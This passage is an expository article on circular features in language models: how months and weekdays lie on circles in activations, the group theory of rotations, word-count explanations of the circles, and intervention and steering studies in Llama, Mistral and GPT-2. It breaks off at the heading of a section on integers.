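# Rotations on circular and helical number features in language models

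## Circles, rotations, groups and generators

Circular and helical features are patterns in a neural network's internal numbers in which the values of a concept, such as the months of the year or the integers, lie in order around a circle or wind around a straight axis like the thread of a screw. Researchers have found them in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Some small transformers trained only on arithmetic add two numbers by adding the angles at which the numbers lie. Rotating a circle is also the standard first example of a group action in mathematics. This raises the questions of whether these networks have learned group actions in the strict sense, and whether describing a feature by repetitions of one basic step predicts anything that a list of positions does not.

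### Activations and how to change them

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The transformer's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text, unlike its weights, which are fixed after training. For example, the activations at the token "August" depend on the words before it.

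The vector at each token position passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer adds two updates to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. One update, from the attention heads, brings in information from earlier positions. The other, from the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), is computed separately at each position from the vector there. In a prompt such as "what month is six months after August?", the model predicts its answer from the vector at the last token, and information about August gets there only through attention heads. The vectors at "August" and at the last token are separate, so a circle at one position does not guarantee a circle at the other.

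A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that can be read off the activations. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define it as a function from a subset of inputs to a vector of d numbers. Much of the earlier work took d to be 1. The older form of the linear representation hypothesis claimed that every feature lies along a line, and that an activation is a sum of a few such features out of a great many. Engels and colleagues dispute the first claim. The months in their data need two coordinates, which lie in a flat plane in activation space. The feature is therefore two-dimensional, but still linear in the sense that a linear map picks it out. They fit this map, called a probe, by least squares, so that the activation of month number m lands as near as possible to the point (cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)). A concept whose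 values lie in order around a circle is a circular feature, and the plane here is a Fourier plane of period 12.

A probe tells an outside observer what is readable. To find out what the network uses, researchers intervene: they run it on one prompt, overwrite part of its activations, and let the remaining layers finish. When the replacement comes from the same part of another run, this is an interchange intervention. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, confine the exchange to a small subspace. If h_o is the original vector, h_c the vector from the other run, and Q a matrix whose perpendicular unit columns span the subspace, the new vector is

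h = h_o + Q(Qᵀh_c − Qᵀh_o),

and everything outside the subspace stays as it was. Suppose the subspace holds the starting month and nothing else. Then an exchange from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, which is two months after October. Feucht and colleagues find the subspace by training Q, with the network's weights frozen, until exchanges have the predicted effect as often as possible. A subspace that passes this test on fresh prompts is a causal subspace.

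### Turning the calendar

The rotation matrix

R(θ) = [[cos θ, −sin θ], [sin θ, cos θ]],

with each inner bracket a row, turns every point of the plane anticlockwise about the origin by the angle θ. Successive turns add: R(θ)R(φ) = R(θ + φ), which is just the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. A turn of 0° or of 360° changes nothing.

If January is at 0° and each later month is 30° further on, August is at 7 × 30° = 210°, the point (−0.866, −0.5), because it comes seven months after January. Adding six months is a turn of 6 × 30° = 180°, and R(180°) reverses the sign of both coordinates. The result is (0.866, 0.5), at 210° + 180° = 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or February. In ordinary arithmetic the same sum takes two steps, 8 + 6 = 14 and then 14 − 12 = 2, but the rotation wraps past December without a separate subtraction. This is pure geometry and doesn't depend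 on any trained network.

### Groups, actions and representations

A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave all others unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that undoes it. The cyclic group of n elements, C_n, consists of the numbers 0, 1, …, n−1 under addition modulo n, which means adding and then taking the remainder after dividing by n. For example, counting forward through the months of the year is addition in C₁₂.

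A group action is a rule by which group elements move the points of a set. The identity must leave every point where it is, and moving by h and then by g must give the same result as moving once by the combined element gh. The first example in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) is the calendar, where C₁₂ acts on the twelve months and element k sends each month to the one k months later. In "August plus six", August is a point and six is a group element. No month is inherently the zero, and Storan and colleagues describe a set of this kind as "a group that has forgotten its identity element". One can identify the months with the elements of C₁₂ only after picking a starting month, which is January by convention but could be any other.

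A representation of a group is a group action by matrices. Each element g gets a matrix ρ(g), and ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). (A network's "internal representation" of a month is a different use of the word, which "activations" or "features" can replace.) For C₁₂, ρ(k) = R(30° × k) is a representation. So is ρ(k) = R(60° × k), which takes the months around the circle twice a year, in a Fourier plane of period 6. Neighbouring months are well separated in that plane, but months six apart coincide because six months is a full turn. For example, February lies at 60° and August at 420°, which is the same angle.

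An irreducible representation does not split into smaller independent blocks. For the cyclic group Cₙ acting on real vectors, the irreducible blocks are planes that rotate a whole number of times per cycle and a one-dimensional block in which nothing moves. When n is even, there is also a one-dimensional block in which each step flips the sign. (Non-commutative groups, where the order of combination matters, need larger blocks.) Any action of C₁₂ on activation space by orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, can therefore be described by a choice of Fourier planes and a few lines. This makes "Fourier features" and "an orthogonal action of a cyclic group" nearly two descriptions of the same object, so it will be hard to get more predictions from one than from the other.

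### One step, and less than one step

A generator is an element whose repetition produces all the others. The generators of C₁₂ are 1, 5, 7 and 11, while steps of 2 reach only every second month. A representation maps the generator 1 to a matrix M with M¹² = I, where I is the identity matrix, and a move of k months to the power Mᵏ.

C₁₂ contains nothing between one month and the next, but the circle does. To describe continuous motion one uses the matrix exponential,

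exp(tA) = I + tA + t²A²/2! + t³A³/3! + …,

which satisfies exp(sA)exp(tA) = exp((s + t)A) for any square matrix A. The matrices exp(tA) therefore give an action of the real numbers under addition, fractional steps included, and A is its infinitesimal generator. (A transport operator is an infinitesimal generator of this kind that someone has fitted to data.) For rotations of the plane the right choice is

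J = [[0, −1], [1, 0]],

which is itself a turn of 90°. Two such turns reverse the plane, so J² = −I, and hence J³ = −J and J⁴ = I. The even powers in the series all become multiples of I and the odd powers multiples of J:

exp(θJ) = (1 − θ²/2! + θ⁴/4! − …)I + (θ − θ³/3! + θ⁵/5! − …)J = cos θ · I + sin θ · J = R(θ),

with θ in radians. The geometry is simple too. Jx is the vector x turned through a right angle, so it points along the circle at x and gives the direction in which x begins to move.

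A one-month step is the rotation exp((π/6)J), and a half-month step is exp((π/12)J), a turn of 15°. The twelve monthly positions do not determine the infinitesimal generator, because (π/6 + 2π)J gives the same one-month step with an extra full turn. Its half-month step is a turn of 195°, which ends opposite the point reached by the 15° turn. Evidence for a particular infinitesimal generator therefore has to come from positions between the months. On a helix, a step also moves the point along an axis.

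### Three claims about a circle

Discussions of circular features easily move from "the months lie on a circle" to "the model rotates the circle", and so conflate at least three different claims. The classification below is meant to organize the evidence and is not an established taxonomy, though Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) recommend something similar in *Spokes, not a Ring*, where they urge researchers to distinguish an observed shape from the meaning and the computation inferred from it. Here, a(m, c) is the activation that month m produces in context c, the rest of the sentence.

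The first, geometric claim is that the points lie where a rotation would put them. For the twelve months, this means that in some plane their activations lie near the corners of a regular twelve-sided polygon, in calendar order.

The second is equivariance. A single fixed map M takes each month's activation to the next month's, M a(m, c) ≈ a(m + 1, c), including for months and contexts that weren't used to find M. If this holds for every month and context, and M¹² = I, then C₁₂ acts on the activations, and this action matches its action on the calendar.

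The third claim is that when the network answers "six months after August", one of its components applies the map for six months to the activation for August, and the answer depends on the result. This mechanism does not follow from equivariance, which could hold perfectly without any layer applying M.

A model can represent days or months on a circle without using rotation to add them. Engels and colleagues found circles of days and months in GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, but it solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems and 10 of 144 month problems, about what guessing would score. Llama-3.1-8B is a clearer example because it has the circle and can do the sums. Feucht and colleagues find that it adds six and eight to get fourteen, as if the months were ordinary numbers, and then converts the total to February.

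### Why a cycling map proves so little

If we fit a matrix that sends the average activation for each of the twelve months to that of the next, we should expect it to work without error. An exact fit is therefore weak evidence that we have discovered a generator.

If n vectors v₀, v₁, …, vₙ₋₁ are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, a linear map can send them anywhere. In particular, there is a linear map M that sends each vᵢ to vᵢ₊₁, sends vₙ₋₁ back to v₀, and leaves every vector perpendicular to all of them unchanged. This map satisfies Mⁿ = I exactly. The construction doesn't depend on the order of the vectors, so for the twelve months it works equally well with alphabetical order or any other of the 11! = 39,916,800 cyclic orders. Twelve vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions will almost always be independent. The matrix also has far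 more entries than there are equations to satisfy. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, it has about 16.8 million entries, and twelve transitions impose only 49,152 equations on them. *Frame multiplication theory and a vector-valued DFT and ambiguity function* (2017) contains a more extreme version of this result. If the vectors form a basis, any table for combining their labels in pairs, even one that breaks every group law, extends to a consistent product on the whole space.

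The cycling map still exists if researchers subtract the average first, as they usually do. The centred vectors sum to zero, so they are no longer independent, but shuffling them preserves that one relation.

The M of this construction need not look like a rotation. For the two vectors (1, 0) and (0, 10) it is [[0, 0.1], [10, 0]], which stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks the other. One might therefore ask for an orthogonal M, and this is a real condition. An orthogonal map preserves inner products, so it can cycle the vectors only if ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ = ⟨vᵢ₊₁, vⱼ₊₁⟩ for every pair, which says that the inner product depends only on the difference j − i modulo n. The converse holds too. If the inner products have this property, then for any weights aᵢ

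‖Σ aᵢvᵢ₊₁‖² = Σ aᵢaⱼ⟨vᵢ₊₁, vⱼ₊₁⟩ = Σ aᵢaⱼ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ = ‖Σ aᵢvᵢ‖².

So the rule "replace each vᵢ by vᵢ₊₁" preserves the length of every weighted sum. In particular, it sends zero sums to zero sums, so it is consistent even when the vectors are not linearly independent, and it extends to an orthogonal map of the whole space. *Frame multiplication theory* gives the general theorem for finite groups, which is essentially due to Vale and Waldron. By this theorem, a spanning set of vectors labelled by group elements is the orbit of one vector under a representation by length-preserving matrices exactly when each inner product depends only on the group difference of the two labels.

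For a cyclic group, the table of inner products, called the Gram matrix, is then circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted by one place. Twelve arbitrary vectors can have 78 different inner products, while a circulant table has only 7, one for each interval from zero to six months. Real data could easily fail to fit this pattern, so a close fit is evidence about the shape.

A circulant Gram matrix is still weak evidence that a model represents a calendar, let alone that it computes with one. Twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length have a circulant Gram matrix in any order. Something close to this case occurs in language models. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) studies the output vectors, one per token, that a model compares with its final activation to score the next token. Its theory predicts a circulant Gram matrix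 for the weekdays. For interchangeable words, such as fork, knife, plate, cup and glass, it predicts vectors of equal length with nearly equal inner products between all pairs. But a matrix with one value on the diagonal and one value everywhere else is also circulant. To the extent that the prediction holds, an orthogonal map of order five carries fork to knife, knife to plate, and so on back to fork, but the existence of this map doesn't show that the model uses it in a computation. The months differ in that their inner products vary smoothly with the interval between months, so the slow Fourier planes dominate and the circle is visible.

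A circle of months can arise from word statistics without any computation on the months. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word2vec-style embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector and are trained only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. With enough dimensions, the inner products of these vectors reproduce a normalised table of co-occurrences. In ordinary text, how often two months occur together, relative to how common each is, depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. The table is therefore close to circulant, its principal directions are sines and cosines, and the months lie on circles whose radii follow from the Fourier coefficients of the co-occurrence curve. The circle remained when they deleted all the month–month entries from the table for English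 Wikipedia, because many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also associated with seasons.

Storan and colleagues rederive the result using group theory and check it on a Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. An average over month pairs at the same interval accounts for most of the variation in month co-occurrence (R² = 0.87). The embedded months match the predicted circles with a mean cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels are shuffled. The median step in the main plane is 31°, compared with 30° for a perfect circle. The geometric claim therefore holds up very well in a system that has no layers and cannot do addition.

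### What would count as better evidence

The remedy is to test the map on a month left out of the fit entirely. Leaving out only one transition, say June to July, is not enough. If the fit includes all twelve months and requires M¹² = I, the other eleven transitions already force M to send June to July. Even with July left out, the remaining months do not determine where it should be if M may be any matrix, because July's vector can point in a direction that no other month has. To predict July, one has to restrict M beforehand, for instance to a 30° rotation in one plane estimated from the other eleven months. This restricted map makes the testable prediction that July lies at 180°, opposite January, but it predicts only two coordinates out of thousands.

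Transfer to new contexts shows that the code for days is stable, but by itself it does not support rotation in particular. Gupta and colleagues took web excerpts that end in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. Changing the context shifted all seven points together and did not rotate them around the ring. The point for day m in context c, a(m, c), is therefore roughly vₘ + u_c, where vₘ depends on the day and u_c on the context. A map M that advances each day by one gives vₘ₊₁ + Mu_c, which is correct only if M leaves u_c unchanged. A map that rotates the weekday plane will fail whenever the context shifts points within that plane, unless one first subtracts each context's average, as Gupta and colleagues do. With that correction the map should transfer well, but so should a map that permutes the days in an arbitrary order, because the additive form guarantees it.

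A composition test can also pass automatically. On the fitted points, M⁶ sends August to February because M was built to take each of those six steps. The test is informative when a second map for "six months later", fitted to separate data, equals M⁶, or when repeated steps carry a left-out value to the right place. These tests are demanding because small errors add up. A fitted step of 31° instead of 30° would be 12° off after a year.

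These tests only compare activations with other activations, so testing the mechanism requires an intervention. Engels and colleagues set the circular coordinates of the starting day or month to those of a different one and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over prompts. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, interventions at early layers moved the answer towards the new target almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did, so the later layers do use the position on the circle. This is good evidence about how the network reads "August", but much weaker evidence about how it combines August with "six", because a network that converts the angle to the number eight and does ordinary addition would respond in the same way. Showing that a network rotates requires finding where it combines the two inputs, changing the number of months there, and seeing an angle turn by 30°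 for each month added.

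## Days of the week and months on circles

Engels and colleagues found the circles of days and months while searching more generally for features that need more than one dimension. Their method, built on sparse autoencoders, doesn't require anyone to name a feature beforehand.

### Finding the circles

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few vectors from a long fixed list, its dictionary. For each activation, it computes one coefficient per dictionary vector, sets the negative coefficients to zero, and adds up the vectors weighted by the remaining coefficients. A penalty during training keeps most coefficients at zero. Engels and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 vectors for Mistral 7B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, using more than a billion tokens.

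One dictionary vector is enough for a feature that lies along a line. Two vectors could span the plane of a circle, but both would be active at nearly every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The penalty is lower when many vectors are spread around the circle and each represents a short arc. In a toy run with ten dictionary vectors and a single circle, the vectors did spread out in this way. Neighbouring vectors on the circle point in similar directions, so clustering the dictionary vectors by similarity should put the whole circle into one cluster.

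Engels and colleagues divided the roughly 25,000 dictionary vectors of GPT-2's layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. They rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time, skipping tokens where nothing in the cluster was active. They then plotted the rebuilt points along their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the points vary most. In about 500 clusters they found three circles, which showed the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. In Mistral they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 clusters and found the days and months again, but nothing else as clear. The circles usually appear in the second and third components. The first component measures how strongly the feature is active, which also sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone than to a ring.

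A plane of activations could also hold two unrelated one-dimensional features, so they needed a test for whether a two-dimensional feature can be split into simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions. Either a and b are statistically independent, as they assume latitude and longitude are, or the points fall into two non-overlapping groups, with b = 0 for every point in one group. An encoding that gives each dog breed its own axis is reducible in the second way.

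Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so the test uses two scores. The separability index is the mutual information between the two coordinates (how many bits of information one gives about the other), minimised over all rotations. It is high for a circle because, at any rotation, knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around some line, and it is low for a circle. When Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by the product of separability and one minus the mixture index, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The months dropped to 105th when the scores were combined another way, so the test narrows the search a great deal but does not single out the circles.

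Taken literally, the definition also excludes a perfectly discrete circle. If each day were a single point on a regular heptagon and all days were equally common, a line through two corners would contain two sevenths of the points and the rest would lie off it, which makes the feature a mixture. In practice each day is a cloud of points, so the index is lower. The definition therefore suits a continuous ring better than seven separate states, and the plots of days and months alone aren't enough to determine which a model has.

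### Calendar sums and interventions

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Pairing each of the seven days with durations of one to seven days gives 49 weekday prompts, and pairing each of the twelve months with durations of one to twelve months gives 144 month prompts. An answer counts as correct if the model gives the right day a higher score than any other day, or the right month a higher score than any other month.

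| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 fails the calendar tasks despite its circular features. The two larger models do no better than guessing when the weekday problem is written as modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so what they have learned is tied to calendar words.

Of Mistral's 19 wrong months, 17 are the month just before the right one. A model that lands slightly short on a circle would make this error, but so would one that counts from the wrong starting place. Of Llama's 20 wrong weekdays, 18 are Tuesday or Thursday, often far from the right answer. A preference for certain words would produce that pattern, but a noisy rotation would not.

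For the interventions described earlier, Engels and colleagues fitted a circular probe to the activations at the starting day's token, using only the five directions in which these activations vary most. They intervened on every prompt with every alternative day or month, 294 times for weekdays and 1,584 for months. They measured the effect as the score (logit) of the original answer minus the score of the answer the new day should give, so a negative difference means success. For weekdays at layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference was −2.58, which corresponds to the new answer being about thirteen times as probable as the original.

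Intervening on the circle in early layers usually had a larger effect than copying all five directions from another run. The comparison is a little unfair because copying left the rest of the activation in place, and the rest could still carry the old day. The effect fades around layers 15 to 17, where attention heads copy the starting day to the last token.

The sparse autoencoder's plane, found without arithmetic prompts, worked nearly as well in Mistral (−2.01 at layer 8). It also carried over better to neighbouring layers. A probe fitted at layer 8 had no effect when applied at layer 6 (0.029), whereas the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32. This suggests that the plane is a stable part of how Mistral encodes weekdays, and that the probe had partly overfit to layer 8.

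Engels and colleagues then patched in points that no day occupies, at 100 angles and at radii from zero to twice the circle's radius. At layer 5 of Mistral, the highest-scoring day depended on the angle. This suggests that the later layers use the angle, and not just seven memorised points. But the experiment recorded only the highest-scoring day at each point, so it can't show whether the scores change gradually or abruptly from one day to the next.

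The model also represents the answer day on a circle. This circle does not appear in the leading principal components at the last token, because the starting day and the duration account for most of the variation there. Engels and colleagues used regression to remove everything predictable from the starting day alone or from the duration alone. At layer 25 of Mistral, the remainder formed a clear circle, ordered by the answer day. Having circles for both inputs and outputs is compatible with a rotation between them, but equally with converting the days to ordinary numbers and back, which is what Feucht and colleagues found in Llama.

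### From word counts to Fourier coordinates

Karkada and colleagues derive the month circle in static word vectors from word counts, and the derivation is short enough to give in full. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. The normalised table is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

A table entry is zero if two words co-occur as often as expected by chance and positive if they co-occur more often. The inner products wᵢ · wⱼ of the trained vectors reproduce this table, apart from its negative eigenvalues.

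Now suppose that for the months the entry depends only on the interval, so that Mᵢⱼ = C(i − j), where C repeats every twelve months and C(d) = C(−d). Multiply the table by the vector whose j-th entry is cos(2πkj/12), and substitute j = i − d:

Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πk(i − d)/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12), with λₖ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12).

The last step uses the formula for the cosine of a difference. The sine terms cancel because C takes the same value at d and −d. So the cosine wave comes back unchanged except for the factor λₖ, and the same holds for the sine wave, with the same factor. These waves are the eigenvectors of the table. Writing the table in terms of them gives

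C(i − j) = (1/12)[λ₀ + 2λ₁ cos(2π(i − j)/12) + 2λ₂ cos(4π(i − j)/12) + … + λ₆(−1)^(i−j)],

where the dots stand for the terms with k = 3, 4 and 5. Each cosine of a difference is the inner product of two points on a circle. If the λₖ are not negative, the vectors

wₘ = √(1/6) · (√λ₁ cos(2πm/12), √λ₁ sin(2πm/12), √λ₂ cos(4πm/12), √λ₂ sin(4πm/12), …)

therefore have the right inner products, once one subtracts the average (the λ₀ term) and adds a last coordinate that alternates in sign for λ₆. Any other vectors with these inner products are a rotated or reflected copy. The month circle is the first pair of coordinates, a Fourier plane of period 12, and its radius is proportional to √λ₁.

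In the Wikipedia data, C falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. For many evenly spaced words, this makes the radius of the k-th circle proportional to 1/√(1 + (πkσ)²), where σ is the distance, in half-years, over which C shrinks by a factor of e. If that distance were three months, the second circle would have 56% of the radius of the first, and the third 39%. Because the first circle is the largest, a plot of the top two components shows a circle, and adding a third component bends it into a saddle shape. Storan and colleagues measured a median step of 66° per month in the second plane of their Wikipedia vectors, where the theory predicts 60°.

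The formula also fits activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, which Karkada and colleagues collected with the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by a month. The static vector for "May" is in the wrong place because "may" is also a verb, so they leave it out when they compute the components. In Gemma, the context resolves the ambiguity, and the ring of months becomes rounder from layer to layer. A language model therefore does more than reproduce word counts, but in this case the extra processing improves the same circle.

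Karkada and colleagues also explain why the circle survives the deletion of the month–month entries. Suppose each seasonal word i is most common at time of year tᵢ, and its frequency at time t is Pᵢ(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is a bump that averages to zero. If words occur independently once the season is given, averaging over the year yields Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)), where K again depends only on the separation between the two words' peak times. The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only the 144 month–month entries. In their test, adding ten strongly seasonal words was enough to put the months back in order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

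### Compression and distance

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, obtain the circle from a different kind of training, in which an autoencoder compresses a list of words to 1,000 numbers and then rebuilds it. Each list records which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The vectors the autoencoder learns for the twelve months form a circle. The twelve month columns of the raw data also form a circle when their principal components are plotted, without any training. The learned vectors form a circle because words that occur together can help to rebuild each other. For example, "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so overlapping vectors for the two save space.

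Their circle depends on compression. With twelve artificial features that have cyclic correlations, the autoencoder arranges them in a ring if it has fewer than six internal dimensions. With six to ten, it places them in opposite pairs, and as the number approaches twelve, each feature gets its own axis and the ring disappears. The word vectors of Karkada and colleagues, by contrast, keep the circle however many dimensions they have, because their training target is the co-occurrence table itself. A language model trained to predict the next token matches neither setting exactly. Both accounts start from the same correlations in text, but they make different predictions about the circle in a much wider network.

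*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) makes a more general proposal about representation manifolds, the curves or surfaces on which the activations for one concept lie. Its hypothesis is that for nearby values of a concept, the cosine similarity of the activations is a decreasing function of the squared distance between the values. If this function is smooth, two unit vectors for values a small distance δ apart have a similarity of about 1 − cδ² for some constant c. The straight-line distance between them is then about √(2 − 2(1 − cδ²)) = √(2c) · δ. Lengths along the curve are therefore proportional to distances between values, so the distance along the circle from one month to another would be proportional to the time between them.

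The exponential curve that Karkada and colleagues fit does not have this property. With that curve, the similarity drops in proportion to δ itself, so the straight-line distance grows like √δ, and a curve through ever closer values would have infinite length. The twelve months cannot be used to distinguish between the two cases because no two of them are less than a month apart.

None of these explanations requires a network to rotate anything. The symmetry is in the table of counts, which stays nearly the same if every month is moved forward by one. Storan and colleagues likewise distinguish their own subject, text whose statistics happen to have a symmetry, from networks trained on a group operation.

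The counts also contain no information about direction, which a rotation would need. Because Mᵢⱼ = Mⱼᵢ, the table is the same when the months are put in reverse order, so its entries are the same for "one month later" and "one month earlier". A model that answers "two months after April" with June rather than February must have learned the direction from something else, such as word order.

Even if a circle originates in word counts, a later layer could still learn to rotate it. Karkada and colleagues mention modular addition as a possible use for a circle.

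### Between Monday and Tuesday

An infinitesimal generator requires fractional steps, so it matters whether the points between the seven days on the circle mean anything. Some evidence suggests that they do. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the weekday plane. The early phrases lay closer to the previous day and the late ones closer to the next, as one would expect if the angle represented time continuously.

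The other result is about steering, which means changing an activation to change what a model does. In Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day comes five days after Sunday?" and fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days. Moving the activation along this curve shifted the probability smoothly from Monday to Tuesday and on to Friday. Moving it in a straight line from Monday to Friday cut across the ring and produced tokens that are not days.

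They also worked backwards from the output, searching for changes to the activation that would make the output probabilities pass through the days in order. The search didn't use the fitted curve, but the resulting path through activation space had much the same shape. They interpret this as a two-way link between the geometry of activations and the geometry of behaviour, and also report it for months, letters and ages.

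Gupta and colleagues reinterpret both findings. They say the smooth steering took place at layer 28 of Llama's 32, at the position where the model is about to give its answer. Little computation follows, so a smooth path of activations translates fairly directly into a smooth path of probabilities. Halfway along, the model splits its probability between Monday and Tuesday. This reflects how the model expresses an undecided answer, but it need not mean the model has a concept of a time between the two days.

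In their main experiment, they averaged the activations for each day and joined the seven averages with a smooth closed curve. They then steered the model at layer 2 by moving the activation at the weekday's token around this curve in equal steps, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," and measured the layer-28 activation and the output at the full stop. Near a day, a step changed both very little, but between days the same step changed them rapidly, so the response looks like a staircase. The unevenness grew from layer to layer between layers 3 and 31, which means that it builds up gradually and does not come only from the final choice of a token. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

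They also measured sensitivity across a disc extending from the ring's centre to 1.6 times its radius. Sensitivity here is the size of the Jacobian, the matrix that maps small changes in the layer-2 activation to the resulting changes at layer 28. Earlier work had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie where small changes have little effect. The disc has seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each day, which stretch outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

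The size of the effect depends on the direction of the push. The numbers below are the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
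| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, the staircase along the ring is a big effect, while the seven minima in overall sensitivity are differences of 12% and 30%. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, only the effect along the ring remains, and it is weak. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know what causes regions of low sensitivity or whether these regions reliably mark the activations that text produces.

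Alternatively, the steps might come from competition among the output tokens for the seven English day names. To test this, Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output distribution. The signal became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of other tokens showed the same pattern, and the output vectors of the tokens with the strongest sevenfold rhythm were no more similar to those of the weekday tokens than random tokens' vectors were. Competition between the day names therefore explains only part of the staircase.

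The staircase also appears with the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used, if one steers the weekday's token at layer 2. Their smooth result came from a different token position as well as a different layer. The circle at the answer position represents answers. It hardly exists in the early layers, and steering along it never gave the correct day before layer 18. The two results are compatible because they concern different circles.

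### What might lie on the arcs

If the arcs between neighbouring days had a meaning, some text should produce activations there, and time of day is the obvious candidate. Gupta and colleagues used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 clock times and all seven days. In Llama, most of the variation with the hour lies along one direction, at 88° to the weekday plane, and 99.8% of the variation between the hourly averages falls outside that plane. Within the plane, early hours shift towards the day before and late hours towards the day after, as Engels and colleagues described. But the shift is never more than 6.3°, and neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. If the angle followed the clock, with midday at the day's own point, a time eleven hours from midday would be shifted by about 24°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts similar in size to those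 caused by the hour.

A small shift could still affect the model's prediction, so they tested this by intervention. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the predicted hour was an average over 625 ways to write a time, weighted by their probabilities. Moving the weekday's activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. A change of the same size along the difference between late and early activations, with the part along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the activation at the weekday's token influences the predicted hour through directions other than the ring.

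A point between Monday and Tuesday might also represent uncertainty about which of the two days is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five degrees of preference between the two days. As the preference became more even, the activations at the full stop moved inwards along the spoke of one of the two days. For days two apart, the distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 ring radii, while the angle from the nearest spoke barely changed (0.19 and 0.22 of a day). When a sentence favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of the activations had switched to that day's spoke. Averaging over all sentences would have hidden this, because the mean of two clusters lies between them even if no activation does. The evidence is weaker for neighbouring days, where an intermediate position would make the most sense, because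 their clusters overlap too much to separate cleanly.

For natural text, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens from the web corpus FineWeb, each ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the weekday plane and examined the other 32,799. Before they adjusted for context, the points for one day scattered over 0.65 ring radii and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the arcs between days looked well filled. Most of this scatter came from the context shifts discussed earlier, which move all seven days together. Subtracting each context's average reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii and left seven separate clusters.

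However, these excerpts could not have shown the effect of words that follow a day's name. Every excerpt ends in the name of a day, and Llama's activation at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. In a phrase like "Monday at midnight", "midnight" could not have moved the activation at "Monday".

Weekdays in Llama are currently better described as seven discrete states. However, the sensitivity measurements cover only three fairly small models, and the tests with hours, uncertainty and web text used only Llama. Engels and colleagues saw the time-of-day shifts in Mistral. Gupta and colleagues also chose to join the averages into a closed curve in the same way as Wurgaft and colleagues, and a different curve might pass through less sensitive regions.

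Their conclusion may not extend to months. In the clusters that Engels and colleagues found in Mistral, "weekend" tokens lie between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" tokens lie between December and January. The seasonal pattern would be expected under Karkada and colleagues' account, since every seasonal word has its own time of year, which can fall anywhere between two months. One could test whether positions between months have their own meaning by steering from December to January at an early layer and checking whether the model's continuation becomes more wintry halfway.

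## Integers on circles and helices

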